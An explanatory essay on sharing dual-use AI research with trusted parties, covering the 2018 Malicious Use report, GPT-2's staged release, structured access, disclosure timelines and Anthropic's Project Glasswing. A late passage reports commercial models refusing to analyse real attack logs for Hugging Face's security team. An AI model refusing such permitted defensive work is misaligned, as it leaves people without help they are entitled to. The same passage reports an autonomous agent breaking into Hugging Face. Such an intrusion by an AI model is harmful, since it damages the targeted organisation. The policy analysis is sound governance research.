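# Sharing dual-use AI research with trusted parties before wider release

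## What the 2018 report proposed

Dual-use research is research whose results can be used both to protect and to harm. For example, a software company can use a program that finds flaws in its software to repair them, and a criminal can use the same program to break in. Researchers can publish such a result, keep it secret, or choose selective sharing, which means giving a result or capability only to a predetermined group of trusted parties who meet stated criteria. One reason to share selectively is to give defenders a head start, a period in which they can use a finding before attackers have it or something equivalent.

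Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether AI researchers should adopt such an arrangement. Their report came out in February 2018, a year after a workshop in Oxford. It had 26 authors from 14 institutions, including Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the AI company OpenAI and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. It considered only technology that already existed or might plausibly exist within five years, as Cussins (2018) pointed out in *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*. Most of its roughly 100 pages cover threats, such as automated phishing, weaponised drones and forged video. Selective sharing takes up one bullet point in the main text and about a page of Appendix B, a collection of questions for further research.

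### The openness that the authors questioned

In 2018, machine-learning researchers shared much of their work openly, in papers that ranged from a rough outline of a system's design to full source code. Brundage and colleagues thought this openness clearly helped researchers build on each other's work and turn theory into applications. It also meant that other groups could often reproduce a new algorithm within days or weeks, with no guarantee that those groups were friendly. Brundage and colleagues therefore asked whether researchers should sometimes withhold or delay findings for security reasons. Laboratories already withheld some results, but usually to protect intellectual property or avoid being scooped.

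A group can share its work with varying degrees of openness, from a vague description of an achievement, to pseudocode (an outline of the program in near-ordinary language), to source code with a trained model and a tutorial. Many groups at the time released code without the settings that made it work well. Generally, the more a group leaves out, the more skill and computing power others need to recreate the capability, which hinders both criminals and legitimate users.

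### Selective sharing

The main text places the idea under Priority Research Area 2, "Exploring Different Openness Models", and calls it "sharing regimes that favor safety and security". Researchers would share some kinds of result only within a fixed group of individuals and organisations. To belong, a member might have to show that it keeps information secure and follows suitable ethical standards. The only example is offensive cybersecurity research that uses AI. Trusted organisations could exchange such work to find security vulnerabilities, but it would do harm if shared more widely.

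Appendix B adds that a prospective member might need established safety and security routines, or might have to accept random inspections. Other members could carry out the inspections, or an outside agency could do so if the whole group had agreed to give it oversight powers. This arrangement might apply to "particularly powerful or hazardous capabilities", such as those that lend themselves directly to automated hacking.

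According to the appendix, the members would study the material together. Open-source software benefits from having many people who can look at the code and notice problems, and Brundage and colleagues hoped that a closed group could keep a fraction of that benefit at less risk. If the members found no harm in wider diffusion, the material would be published.

The argument that early sharing gives trusted parties a head start on fixing problems comes mainly from the comparison with computer security, where researchers keep an exploit quiet until developers have had an opportunity to fix the flaw. The passage on sharing doesn't make this argument. Elsewhere, the appendix also describes possible institutions that would hold back an AI result until safety measures were ready, while the researchers kept their claim to priority. Who should belong to a group depends on whether it needs good judges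 to assess a result or people who can use a head start to fix problems.

The publication rule's "no harm" standard is stricter than it looks, because dual-use work can do harm almost by definition. The appendix has no procedure for the ordinary case in which members expect some harm and a good deal of benefit, and it sets no deadline.

These gaps are easier to forgive because the idea was tentative. Brundage and colleagues phrased it as a question for research and wrote that they wanted to foster discussion rather than "propose a specific solution". In its summary of the report, OpenAI listed selective sharing among "potential solutions" and described the recipients as "a small set of trusted organizations". That is a little narrower than the original, which allowed for individuals and did not specify a small group.

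The report also left unclear what would be shared. Its phrase "capability information and data" could cover a research finding, such as the description of a new attack, or a copy of a trained model. A finding may still take skill to use, while a working copy of a model takes much less, and its developer can no longer watch what the recipient does with it. Supervised use, in which outsiders send requests to a model that stays on the developer's computers, carries different risks, and the report treated it under a separate heading.

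### Two companion ideas

The 2018 report proposed central access licensing, in which a provider lets customers use a capability through a central service but keeps the underlying code. The provider can limit how fast customers use the capability, which makes some large-scale attacks impractical, and can forbid malicious uses in its terms, which gives it legal recourse. Companies already sold image recognition and sentiment analysis this way in 2018. Later writers call a closely related approach structured access.

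In a pre-publication risk assessment, researchers analyse what would happen if a capability became widely available, and use that analysis to decide whether to publish a result and how much of it to release. Computer-security researchers routinely do this, often publishing a proof of concept that demonstrates a flaw while withholding a fully working exploit. Selective sharing could be one outcome of this assessment, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledged that the three ideas partly overlap.

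The report's example of a risky result was software that imitates a particular person's voice, which the company Lyrebird was reportedly about to offer as a service. Fraudsters could use it for spear phishing (deceptive messages tailored to one victim), and propagandists could use it for disinformation, but security testers would have good uses for it. The report raised the example only under risk assessment, as a case where full publication might be too dangerous, but it also applies easily to the other two arrangements.

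With risk assessment alone, the developers would weigh the likely fraud before release, and might then publish a paper on the method without the trained model. With selective sharing, they might give the model to the security teams of a few banks and to researchers who work on detecting forged audio. They would test whether telephone identity checks could withstand it, and the developers would release it more widely if the tests found no harm. With central access, the public could type in a sentence and get back a recording, but only the developers would hold the model. They could cap the number of recordings or cut off a customer who impersonated someone.

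Central access gives many people shallow access to a technology, while selective sharing gives a few people deep access. The report conceded that central access keeps the technology away from well-intentioned researchers as well as criminals. An attacker may also be able to send a model many inputs, record its answers, and work out enough of its internals to rebuild it.

### The precedent of coordinated disclosure

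The report's main precedent was responsible disclosure, a computer security practice now more commonly called coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a security flaw tells those who can fix it before telling the public, usually with a deadline.

The usual deadline has been 90 days. Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, explained the procedure in an FAQ last updated in July 2025. The team sent the software's maker a detailed technical description of the flaw. If a fix reached users within 90 days, the team published the details 30 days after the fix. Otherwise it published them at the deadline, with up to 14 days' grace if the maker had committed to a date for the fix. Members of the team had previously let makers set the timing for more than a decade, and many fixes took over six months, while some never came. Under the deadline, makers fixed 95.5%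 of 2,131 reported flaws in time.

This record supports telling the people who can repair a flaw, but gives much less support to sharing with a selected group of trusted parties. Coordinated disclosure has an obvious recipient, the software's maker. Project Zero by default refuses requests to share its reports with anyone else, even organisations that the flaw affects, because it has seen such sharing lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent criteria for inclusion. The defaults also differ, since a software flaw becomes public unless somebody justifies a delay, whereas under Appendix B a hazardous capability stays restricted until somebody establishes that its release is harmless.

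Many AI capabilities have no maker to notify and no patch to wait for. Brundage and colleagues raised part of this problem when they asked what the equivalent of patching would be for flaws in AI systems. The problem is harder still for voice imitation, because the weak point is the person listening on the phone. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) warns more generally that disclosure norms vary widely between fields, and that AI researchers should not assume lessons from other fields apply directly.

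The precedent has since changed. In November 2026, Silvanovich announced in *Policy and Disclosure* (2026) that Project Zero would from then on disclose flaws 90 days after reporting them, with few exceptions, whether or not a fix existed. The period falls to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Language models have made attackers more likely to find the same flaw before it is disclosed, and they let attackers work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. Project Zero is shortening the period in steps because software makers warned that cutting it immediately would expose users to unfixed flaws.

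The AI company Anthropic uses its own models to search open-source software for flaws. For reports made from January 2027, its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. The company no longer expects a flaw to stay private for months.

Repairs have not kept pace with reports. By 2 November 2026 Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, though some reports were recent and some had not been independently checked. Even very short embargoes can fail. In a case described in The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim agreed on five days of secrecy with distributors of the Linux operating system. Others who had independently found the same class of flaw published it within hours, before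 any distributor had a patch ready.

### The precedent of information-sharing centres

The Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC) is a closer model for a standing group. Companies in one sector use an ISAC to tell each other about cyberattacks and other threats. The Center for Internet Security's *Election Security Spotlight* traces ISACs to a US presidential directive of May 1998, which authorised each sector of critical infrastructure to set up its own. They operate in the private sector, usually under nonprofit companies, and their members govern them. Most run a 24-hour service for warnings and incident reports, according to the National Council of ISACs, a coordinating body formed in 2003 that now has 28 member organisations.

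Brundage and colleagues called the model only "somewhat analogous", and they were right to qualify the comparison. A hospital that warns other hospitals about a phishing campaign reveals little that an attacker could use, whereas a tool that breaks into computers automatically is far more dangerous to share. The centres are decent evidence that competing firms will exchange sensitive information under rules they set themselves, but weak evidence that such a group could keep a hazardous capability secure.

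Companies don't always speak openly, even about ordinary threats. When the US government revived a threat-sharing forum without its predecessor's liability protections, Errol Weiss of Health-ISAC, the health sector's threat-sharing centre, objected that legal risk keeps companies from discussing sensitive incidents, according to the centre's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*.

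An AI version has been slow to arrive. In February 2026, a US cybersecurity official could not say when an AI information-sharing centre that the White House had ordered the year before would be finished (Nextgov, *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, 2026). That July, the White House announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information on vulnerabilities (Claims Journal, *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026).

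### The authors' own cautions

Brundage and colleagues were wary of their own suggestions because restricting results slows research. They thought this was tolerable if very few results were restricted, as in biotechnology. If restriction became common, somebody would have to build institutions to balance the interests of everyone affected.

They also foresaw that a company might cite the risk of misuse to justify secrecy when its real motive was commercial. They proposed that anyone who adopts a more closed practice should state the reasons openly, so that others can evaluate them. They cited biologists' debate over gain-of-function research, in which scientists make organisms more dangerous to study a threat, as a healthy example.

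Some participants in the Oxford workshop worried more about concentration of power than about any other threat from AI. The report mentions this concern in its discussion of central access licensing but does not pursue it, because its scope is limited to direct malicious use. The same passage notes that antivirus firms and large technology companies already gain advantages over others from the knowledge they accumulate. The concern about concentration of power also applies to selective sharing.

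The 2018 report warned that limits on the spread of code are unlikely to succeed fully on their own, because compliance is never perfect and well-resourced actors can steal the code. It offered more hope of stopping less capable attackers, provided that restraint was combined with more secure systems and better-informed policymakers. A sharing group is therefore more likely to keep code from ordinary criminals than from states, and each new member gives spies another target.

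### What they left open

Appendix B ends its passage on sharing with a list of questions, which come down to these:

- What criteria would show that a person or organisation can handle particularly sensitive information?
- Should every AI development go through a stage of limited sharing, or only some, and how would anyone pick them?
- Would the limits cover code, research papers, informal notes, or all of these?
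- How could groups come to trust each other enough to take part, and would an incentive such as a shared computing cluster help?
- What have existing ISACs done well and badly, and what new risks would a sharing regime create?

Machine-learning researchers surveyed in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) thought that authors should almost always share their results and a detailed description of their methods. A sharing regime that covered papers would conflict with that view much more directly than one that covered only trained models.

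The list doesn't cover whether members may pass on what they learn or who would choose the members. Anthropic has since loosened its rules on sharing findings for partners in Project Glasswing, its restricted programme for the Mythos model, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*. The report suggested an outside agency to inspect the group, but it didn't assign anyone to select members.

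## How the idea relates to staged release, publication norms and structured access

In February 2019, OpenAI, whose staff had helped write the 2018 report, had to settle some of the report's open questions in practice when it announced GPT-2. This language model had been trained on 40 gigabytes of internet text to predict the next word. Given a few opening lines, it could often continue them for several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse on social media, so it published a paper and the smallest version of the model but held back the larger versions.

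### GPT-2's staged release and its partners

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI's nine-month release of GPT-2. The model came in four sizes, measured in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

| Month in 2019 | Model | Published with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February | 124 million parameters | A paper on GPT-2 |
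| May | 355 million | Sample text from all four models, for research on detection and bias |
| August | 774 million | A template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | Code for detecting GPT-2's text |

Larger models generally wrote more convincing text, so OpenAI could see how people used a weaker model before it released a stronger one. It released each version to everyone at once, so staging by size involved no trusted parties.

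Alongside the staged release, OpenAI gave four trusted research groups access to the larger models before the public. Each partner got a copy of a model under a non-commercial agreement, a secure interface for requesting text samples, or both. Under the agreement, the partner could use the model only for an approved project and could not pass it on, a point that Appendix B of the 2018 report had not covered. The partner had to report on its work every four weeks and send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it. OpenAI could refuse permission to publish only on safety grounds.

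Two of the four partners had results by November. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain tested whether people believed GPT-2's news stories. Readers found hand-picked stories from the 355-million-parameter model credible about 66% of the time, and those from the two largest models about 75% of the time, which was statistically similar to real New York Times articles. In a follow-up without hand-picking, the difference between the two largest models was smaller than the difference between the 355-million and 774-million-parameter models. This was useful for the last release decision because it suggested that the final increase in size would add relatively little danger.

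A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on four collections of extremist writing and found that the model picked up the nuances of an ideology fairly quickly. An existing detector missed most of the resulting text. However, it almost never flagged human writing as machine-generated, so an account would be suspicious if even 1 or 2% of its posts were flagged. The University of Texas at Austin was still studying how retraining affects detection, and the University of Oregon was still developing tests for bias.

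OpenAI's monitoring found people discussing misuse online, but no sign that they had started writing code for it. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that such monitoring could miss governments and sophisticated criminals. They concluded that staged release mainly affects attackers with low or moderate skill, and that the evidence justified releasing the full model. OpenAI had written in August that staging and partnerships together were "likely to be a key foundation of responsible publication in AI".

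The partnerships were hard to scale because each one took extensive negotiation. Solaiman and colleagues suggested vetting participants once and then giving them several models on the same terms. That would have been much closer to the standing group described in the 2018 report. They also warned that each additional partner makes a leak or a hack more likely.

OpenAI chose its own partners. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommended that a neutral board choose who gets early access in a staged release, partly so that auditors could share unflattering results without fear of losing access.

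### Objections to withholding GPT-2

*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral dissertation, draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers to reconstruct how the field reacted to GPT-2. Many researchers doubted that the model was dangerous. Its methods were familiar, and it had beaten the previous best model by only a small margin on a standard test of word prediction. One researcher cited that margin on Twitter to question the danger.

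OpenAI had called the decision an experiment and said it was unsure the decision was right. Its staff thought the quality of GPT-2's text was new even if the methods were not. They also wanted the field to practise caution before the stakes rose, and one senior employee told Shevlane that norms had to start changing now to be ready in five years. This argument for early practice is better than the one about GPT-2's own dangers, for which there was little evidence, but anyone who makes it also concedes much to the critics. The lack of observed misuse doesn't prove the critics right, because the public had only the two smaller models until August.

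Other researchers objected that they could not study or check GPT-2 without access to it. A model of its size has too many capabilities and quirks for one paper to cover, and scientists normally explore them collectively. Some were annoyed that journalists had tried the model before they had. OpenAI's policy staff replied that machine-learning researchers could help with detecting fake text but knew little about how propagandists would use it, so OpenAI was also consulting disinformation experts. Shevlane thought some critics put too much faith in openness, but OpenAI had too little capacity for outside research, in his view. In April 2019, a member of OpenAI's policy team had warned a colleague that they were nowhere near having enough research to make good decisions.

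Some people also suspected that OpenAI was advertising. It was raising capital in 2019 and moving away from being a non-profit, and calling a model too powerful to release implies that it is impressive. The 2018 paper had anticipated that companies might have such motives. OpenAI replied that AI researchers could not solve misuse alone, so it had to alert governments and the public.

### How long the withholding lasted

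OpenAI's restrictions gave some researchers a reason to build substitutes. A team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI asked for access to GPT-2. According to its lead researcher, Rowan Zellers, OpenAI offered a demonstration of one of the smaller versions but no control over how the model chose its words. The team instead built Grover, a similar model that specialised in fake news, and published it in May 2019 with a detector.

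The Grover team also held back its largest generator, but sent it to researchers who asked by email. Zellers checked applicants by searching for their names on Google. This was selective sharing with very weak criteria for access.

In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had reproduced the largest version of GPT-2 and planned to release it. OpenAI's Jack Clark told him more about how propagandists might use such a model, but did not fully persuade him. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the safety of future superintelligent AI, then argued that a norm of caution would matter later, even though GPT-2 itself mattered little. Leahy immediately changed his mind. His copy turned out to be much worse than the original.

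Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduate students at Brown University, had wanted to study GPT-2 but had not got access. In August 2019 they released a 1.5-billion-parameter replication, which generally performed a little worse than OpenAI's largest GPT-2 model and better than its second largest. Google gave them about $500,000 worth of computing. It had a commercial reason to help, because replications showed off its specialised chips. Gokaslan said they wasted most of the computing, and he thought a patient person could train such a model for under $10,000.

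In September, the software company Salesforce released a model slightly larger than OpenAI's. A senior OpenAI employee told Shevlane that the company published its own model in November partly because similar models were available. Shevlane estimates that the policy delayed malicious actors by four to seven months.

Many organizations voluntarily held back their models. The AI companies Hugging Face and AI21 followed OpenAI's schedule, and the chipmaker Nvidia withheld an even larger model. But a few teams that disagreed were enough to end the delay, and many teams were capable of doing so. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Replication was feasible because the method was public, the training text came from the open internet, and the computing was affordable. A model with a secret method or a much higher cost might take others longer to replicate.

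A model might also leak much earlier than planned. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service in 2022. Somebody leaked the model 12 days later, before its planned release. By 2026, developers of the most capable models were more likely to stage a release by audience than by model size, starting with selected users as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing.

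### Publication norms

Both sides of the GPT-2 dispute borrowed arguments from computer security. OpenAI called its policy "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Gokaslan objected that security researchers often delay publication by only about a month, and the Grover team argued that defenders need to know how an attack works. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe examined these arguments in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*.

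Shevlane and Dafoe compared how much a publication adds to an attacker's abilities with how much it adds to a defender's. A publication adds little for attackers who would have obtained the knowledge anyway, or who cannot understand and apply it. The attackers who gain most are skilled enough to use a result but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe thought researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, rather than excuse a publication because someone else would soon publish the same thing.

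The same considerations apply to defenders, along with three more:

- how many additional people will work on a solution once they know of the problem
- whether an effective solution exists
- how much it costs to get that solution to everyone who needs it

There is a good case for disclosing software flaws. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and it reaches many computers automatically. Attackers may well find the flaw on their own, so keeping it secret protects users less. Shevlane and Dafoe contrasted software flaws with a weakness in master-key systems that a researcher published in 2003. Anyone with one ordinary key to a building could work out the master key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks with a system that had no master key.

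"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge: Does Publishing AI Research Reduce Misuse?" concludes that openness probably brings fewer security benefits in AI than in computer security. GPT-2 fits this view fairly well. OpenAI's best detector recognised the largest model's text about 95% of the time, but OpenAI thought a detector in real use would need to reach at least 99.9%. Cornell researchers also found that readers often explained away a story's inaccuracies, which a software update can't fix.

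Shevlane and Dafoe stated that their argument covers only deliberate misuse and leaves out the benefits of open science, which might outweigh a loss of security. The argument also doesn't force a choice between publishing and secrecy. They noted that researchers can share some knowledge or tools selectively, by circulating them only among scientists.

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include AI companies and civil-society groups, tried to develop shared expectations from the debate. In March 2019 it held a dinner with OpenAI where researchers and managers discussed whether companies should check for malicious uses before publishing, but they did not agree. Its *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) made six recommendations, two for each of three groups. It recommended that individual researchers report more about their work, including its likely consequences and the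 computing it used, and make it normal to discuss consequences. Research leaders should review consequences earlier and commend people who identify harmful ones. Conferences and journals should ask peer reviewers to consider consequences and set up a separate review for risky papers.

None of the six recommendations is to delay publication or to share results only with trusted parties. They develop the 2018 report's idea of pre-publication risk assessment. A separate review could lead to a delay, but the paper lists reduced scientific openness as one risk of its own proposals. The paper also mentions GPT-2's staged release as a pilot. By 2026, some companies had moved from general expectations to written rules for particular kinds of findings, such as Anthropic's deadlines for disclosing software flaws its models discover.

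### Structured access

In June 2020 OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, keeping the model on its own computers and letting approved customers send it text through an online interface. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) made this the leading example of a new way to deploy AI. He defined structured access as a controlled interaction between a user and an AI system. The controls should prevent the user from using the system harmfully and from escaping the controls by modifying or reproducing it.

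A developer can control how its model is used through the model itself or through the procedure for getting access to it. For example, a developer that doesn't want its model to diagnose patients could remove medical text from the training data or turn away customers who plan to offer diagnoses. OpenAI allowed some uses of GPT-3, such as extracting keywords, banned others, such as spam, and judged sensitive ones case by case. It could monitor what customers did, change the rules and cut off anyone who broke them.

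These controls do little if users have their own copy of the model, because they can retrain it to do what the developer prevented. The developer therefore keeps the model and its training code private and protects them from theft. It can also cap the number of requests, which makes it harder to rebuild the model from its answers. The developer can still make approved modifications for users on its own machines.

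Shevlane thought that developers could not get this degree of control by choosing which information to release. Someone who knows enough to use a technology for good generally knows enough to misuse it. Microsoft researchers published a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, but users could easily find replacement code online. Developers also can't take information back or be sure that recipients won't pass it on, and this is equally true of copies they give to trusted parties.

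For these reasons Shevlane classed GPT-2 as selective disclosure rather than structured access. The classification fits the public release better than the partnerships, because a partner who could only request samples through OpenAI's secure interface had something very like structured access.

The new approach was easier to sustain because GPT-3 took over 100 times as much compute to train as GPT-2. In February 2022, about two years after OpenAI trained GPT-3, Shevlane still knew of no equivalent model that anyone could freely download.

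The closest precursor to structured access in the 2018 report is central access licensing, which also let people use a capability without receiving the code. Brundage and colleagues asked how well a provider could tell whether a use was malicious, and Shevlane partly answers this with his proposals for vetting and monitoring. His main addition is the emphasis on preventing modification and reproduction. Selective sharing, by contrast, would give recipients the sensitive material itself.

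Structured access can be combined with sharing among trusted parties. Shevlane suggested giving approved researchers deeper access than ordinary customers get, on condition that they not disclose anything that would help others copy the model. Shevlane also suggested, in *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, that developers could leave decisions about permitted uses to a neutral third party. By 2026, developers ordinarily sold their most capable models through remote access. Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber combined remote access with selective admission of users.

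### What the 2018 report influenced

The best evidence that the 2018 report influenced the GPT-2 release is that Miles Brundage and Jack Clark worked on both the report and the GPT-2 release paper. A co-author of the report at OpenAI told Shevlane that "for things like publication norms, talk is cheap" and that doing something was harder. Soon after the report came out, OpenAI adopted a charter in which it predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its traditional publishing. Shevlane considers the report part of the groundwork for the GPT-2 decision.

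It's harder to show that the 2018 report caused OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2. Some OpenAI staff were already thinking about the risks of open publication when the report appeared, so the report and the decision may both have come from the same concern. Staff gave Shevlane more immediate reasons for the decision: their own experiments with the model, disinformation around recent US elections, and a Google blog post that made them expect a rival system. Solaiman and colleagues don't include the 2018 report among their 82 references.

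These links concern the report's general question of whether to hold results back. The four partnerships only resemble the proposal for selective sharing. Shevlane's account of GPT-2 doesn't trace them to it, and OpenAI could have taken the idea of telling some people first from computer security instead.

The link to publication norms is mostly indirect. The Partnership on AI cites the 2018 report for its discussion of malicious uses, and Peter Eckersley, who co-wrote the report, also co-wrote the Partnership's summary of the 2019 dinner. Dafoe, another co-author, later wrote about the offence-defence balance with Shevlane. The Partnership's work on publication has a much more direct connection to OpenAI, with which it began in the months after GPT-2.

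The documents contain even less evidence that the 2018 report influenced structured access. Shevlane cites the report on the subject of malicious intent but doesn't mention central access licensing. One OpenAI employee described putting models behind an interface as "unfinished business from GPT-2", which connects GPT-3 to the earlier release. Another said the interface began as an internal research tool that staff then realised they might be able to sell. Other companies already sold AI services this way in 2018, so OpenAI didn't need to learn the method from the report.

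## When a head start protects defenders

The case for giving defenders early access to a dangerous capability depends on four conditions. The recipients must be able to act on what they get. Their fixes must reach the people who use the software. In the meantime, attackers must have no other model or method that gives them roughly the same capability. Finally, the protection must outweigh what everyone outside the group loses from the delay.

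Two papers from 2026 turn this argument into mathematics. They differ mainly in whether attackers can find a substitute.

### The race between patch and exploit

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) treats the release of a model as a game with three players. A laboratory first decides how long defenders will have a new model before attackers can get it. A defender and an attacker then race to patch or exploit the same software flaws, in rounds of one week. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it, and wait for users to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write a working exploit. Once a patch is out, the attacker can also take the shortcut of working out the flaw from it.

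Each week, a player completes the current step with a probability that depends on the model the player has. A step with a probability of 0.25 takes four weeks on average, so the expected time for a series of steps is the sum of 1 divided by each probability. For a single flaw, and leaving out the shortcut, the rates in the paper give these averages:

| Models in use | Attacker has an exploit | Defender ships a patch |
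| --- | --- | --- |
| Both have Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both have Claude Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only the defender has Mythos Preview | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving both sides the newer model speeds both up but doubles the attacker's lead, from about a week and a half to three weeks. Giving it only to the defender puts the defender ahead. Even then, a shipped patch takes another nine weeks to reach all users, regardless of which model is used.

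The defender can finish first despite having the longer path. With the paper's rates for GPT-4o, a much older model, the defender would ship a patch after about 35 weeks and the attacker would need 39. The attacker is faster with later models because those models improved more at writing exploits than at writing patches. From Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the weekly chance of successfully writing an exploit rose from 0.14 to 0.26, while the chance of writing a patch rose from 0.24 to 0.31.

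In the full game, moving both sides from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raises the attack frequency from 0.27 to 0.34 and leaves the defender's overall welfare almost unchanged. For the release of Mythos Preview, with two flaws in play, the laboratory's best policy is to give defenders exclusive access to the model for 24 weekly rounds, which lowers the attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.27. With one flaw, the best window is 12 weeks. When Landolt and colleagues varied the rates to reflect their uncertainty, some period of early access was the best policy in 80 to 95% of runs.

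I would put little weight on the 24-week figure. Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play five security experts and estimate the success rates from benchmark results, rather than measuring them. They also had no public data on what a delay costs a laboratory, so they chose a value, and a higher cost shortens the window.

The bigger problem is that the game assumes two of the four conditions. The attacker cannot get a substitute for the new model and stays one generation behind until the laboratory releases it. A single defender represents all defenders, so none are left waiting for access outside the trusted group. The paper gives good reason to think that a capability gap helps defenders, but it cannot be used to judge whether a laboratory can maintain that gap.

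### When attackers can find a substitute

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, lets attackers look for a substitute by stealing the model, building their own or using a foreign one. Early access then gives an exclusive head start only if the selected defenders deploy their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. The probability of this is

P = μ/(μ+λ) × (1 − e^−(μ+λ)τ)

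Here μ is the rate at which defenders deploy, λ is the rate at which sophisticated attackers find a substitute, and τ is the length of the window in years. The first factor is the chance that defenders would finish first if there were no time limit. The second is the chance that either side finishes before the window closes.

Commey's baseline for λ is 0.95 a year, so attackers take a little over a year on average. Suppose the window lasts half a year. If defenders take three months on average to deploy (μ = 4), the first factor is 0.81 and the second is 0.92, so P is about 74%. If they average a year (μ = 1), the factors are 0.51 and 0.62, and P is about 32%. With Commey's baseline of μ = 2.5, P is about 60%.

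A longer window has limited benefit. Even if the laboratory never released the model, P would rise only to 81% for the fast defenders and 51% for the slow ones. Faster attackers would lower the defenders' odds more. If attackers needed six months instead of a year, the half-year window would succeed 63% of the time for the fast defenders and 26% for the slow ones.

These are illustrations, since Commey did not estimate the rates from data. P describes one representative deployment, not the share of the world's software that the selected defenders look after, which Commey handles separately.

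### Who has to wait longer

Restricting access can delay defenders more than attackers, and in Commey's model this happens whenever attackers find substitutes faster. A state agency may be able to steal an AI model or pay intermediaries for access, which a small hospital usually can't do. In the baseline, a sophisticated attacker has a 61% chance of having a substitute after a year, compared with 50% for a defender outside the trusted group. If the AI model is equally useful to both, releasing it immediately would therefore help the defender more.

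That alone doesn't make release the better policy. Ordinary criminals have few ways to get a substitute, so restriction delays them most, and a release would give them nearly the whole benefit at once. A capability may also be much more useful for attack than for defence. Commey compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Releasing a downloadable model with safeguards came out best in 44% of them, early access for defenders followed by release in 31%, permanent control in 18%, and release with minimal restrictions in 7%. These percentages are not probabilities, and they changed a lot with the ranges Commey chose.

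Restrictions have slowed a defender in at least one real case. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Hugging Face's security team asked commercial models to analyse the attack records, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, a downloadable Chinese model that it ran on its own machines. Commey points out that the incident does not show how often this happens.

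### Project Glasswing and the shortage of fixes

Anthropic put the idea into practice on 7 April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own software and in open-source software. Nolan (2026) reported at the launch that Anthropic was worried the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. Anthropic wanted important software repaired before similar models became common. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries on 2 June, many of them in industries such as power, water and healthcare.

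The partners found flaws very quickly. *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update Anthropic published on 22 May, reports that they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

Patching was much slower for open-source software. Anthropic ran the model itself and sent its findings to the maintainers, many of them volunteers, rather than giving them access to a model. By 22 May it had reported 530 serious flaws and knew of patches for 75. Anthropic gave three reasons for the gap: most reports were still well within the 90-day disclosure window, some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it, and many maintainers were overloaded. Some had asked the company to slow down.

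By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws, counting all severities, and knew of patches for 97 of them, or 6%. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noted that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patches by September. Seven months into the programme, most of the reported flaws still had no known patch.

In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, gives a harsher count of 217 fixes against 37,966 findings. However, most of the findings were candidates that Anthropic had not yet reported to anyone. The 217 comes from Anthropic's public list of individual flaws, which seems to lag behind Anthropic's own totals. In September the list showed only 202 fixes, according to Garrity, less than half the dashboard's figure.

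VulnCheck is more convincing on the burden of checking reports. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), Anthropic said in October that it had more than 29,000 candidate flaws and had manually reviewed only about 6,000. It then launched a scanner that lets maintainers request findings and check them themselves. By early November, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had published 34 such reports. They had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor, and not yet decided on nine.

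Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) had argued in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* that this would happen. When a model makes candidate flaws easy to find, the time of people who review and ship patches becomes the scarce resource. In the game in *The Oracle's Gambit*, too, the rates of writing and testing patches had the most influence on attacks and on the defender's welfare. If those rates depend on a few tired volunteers, a model that is better at finding flaws adds little.

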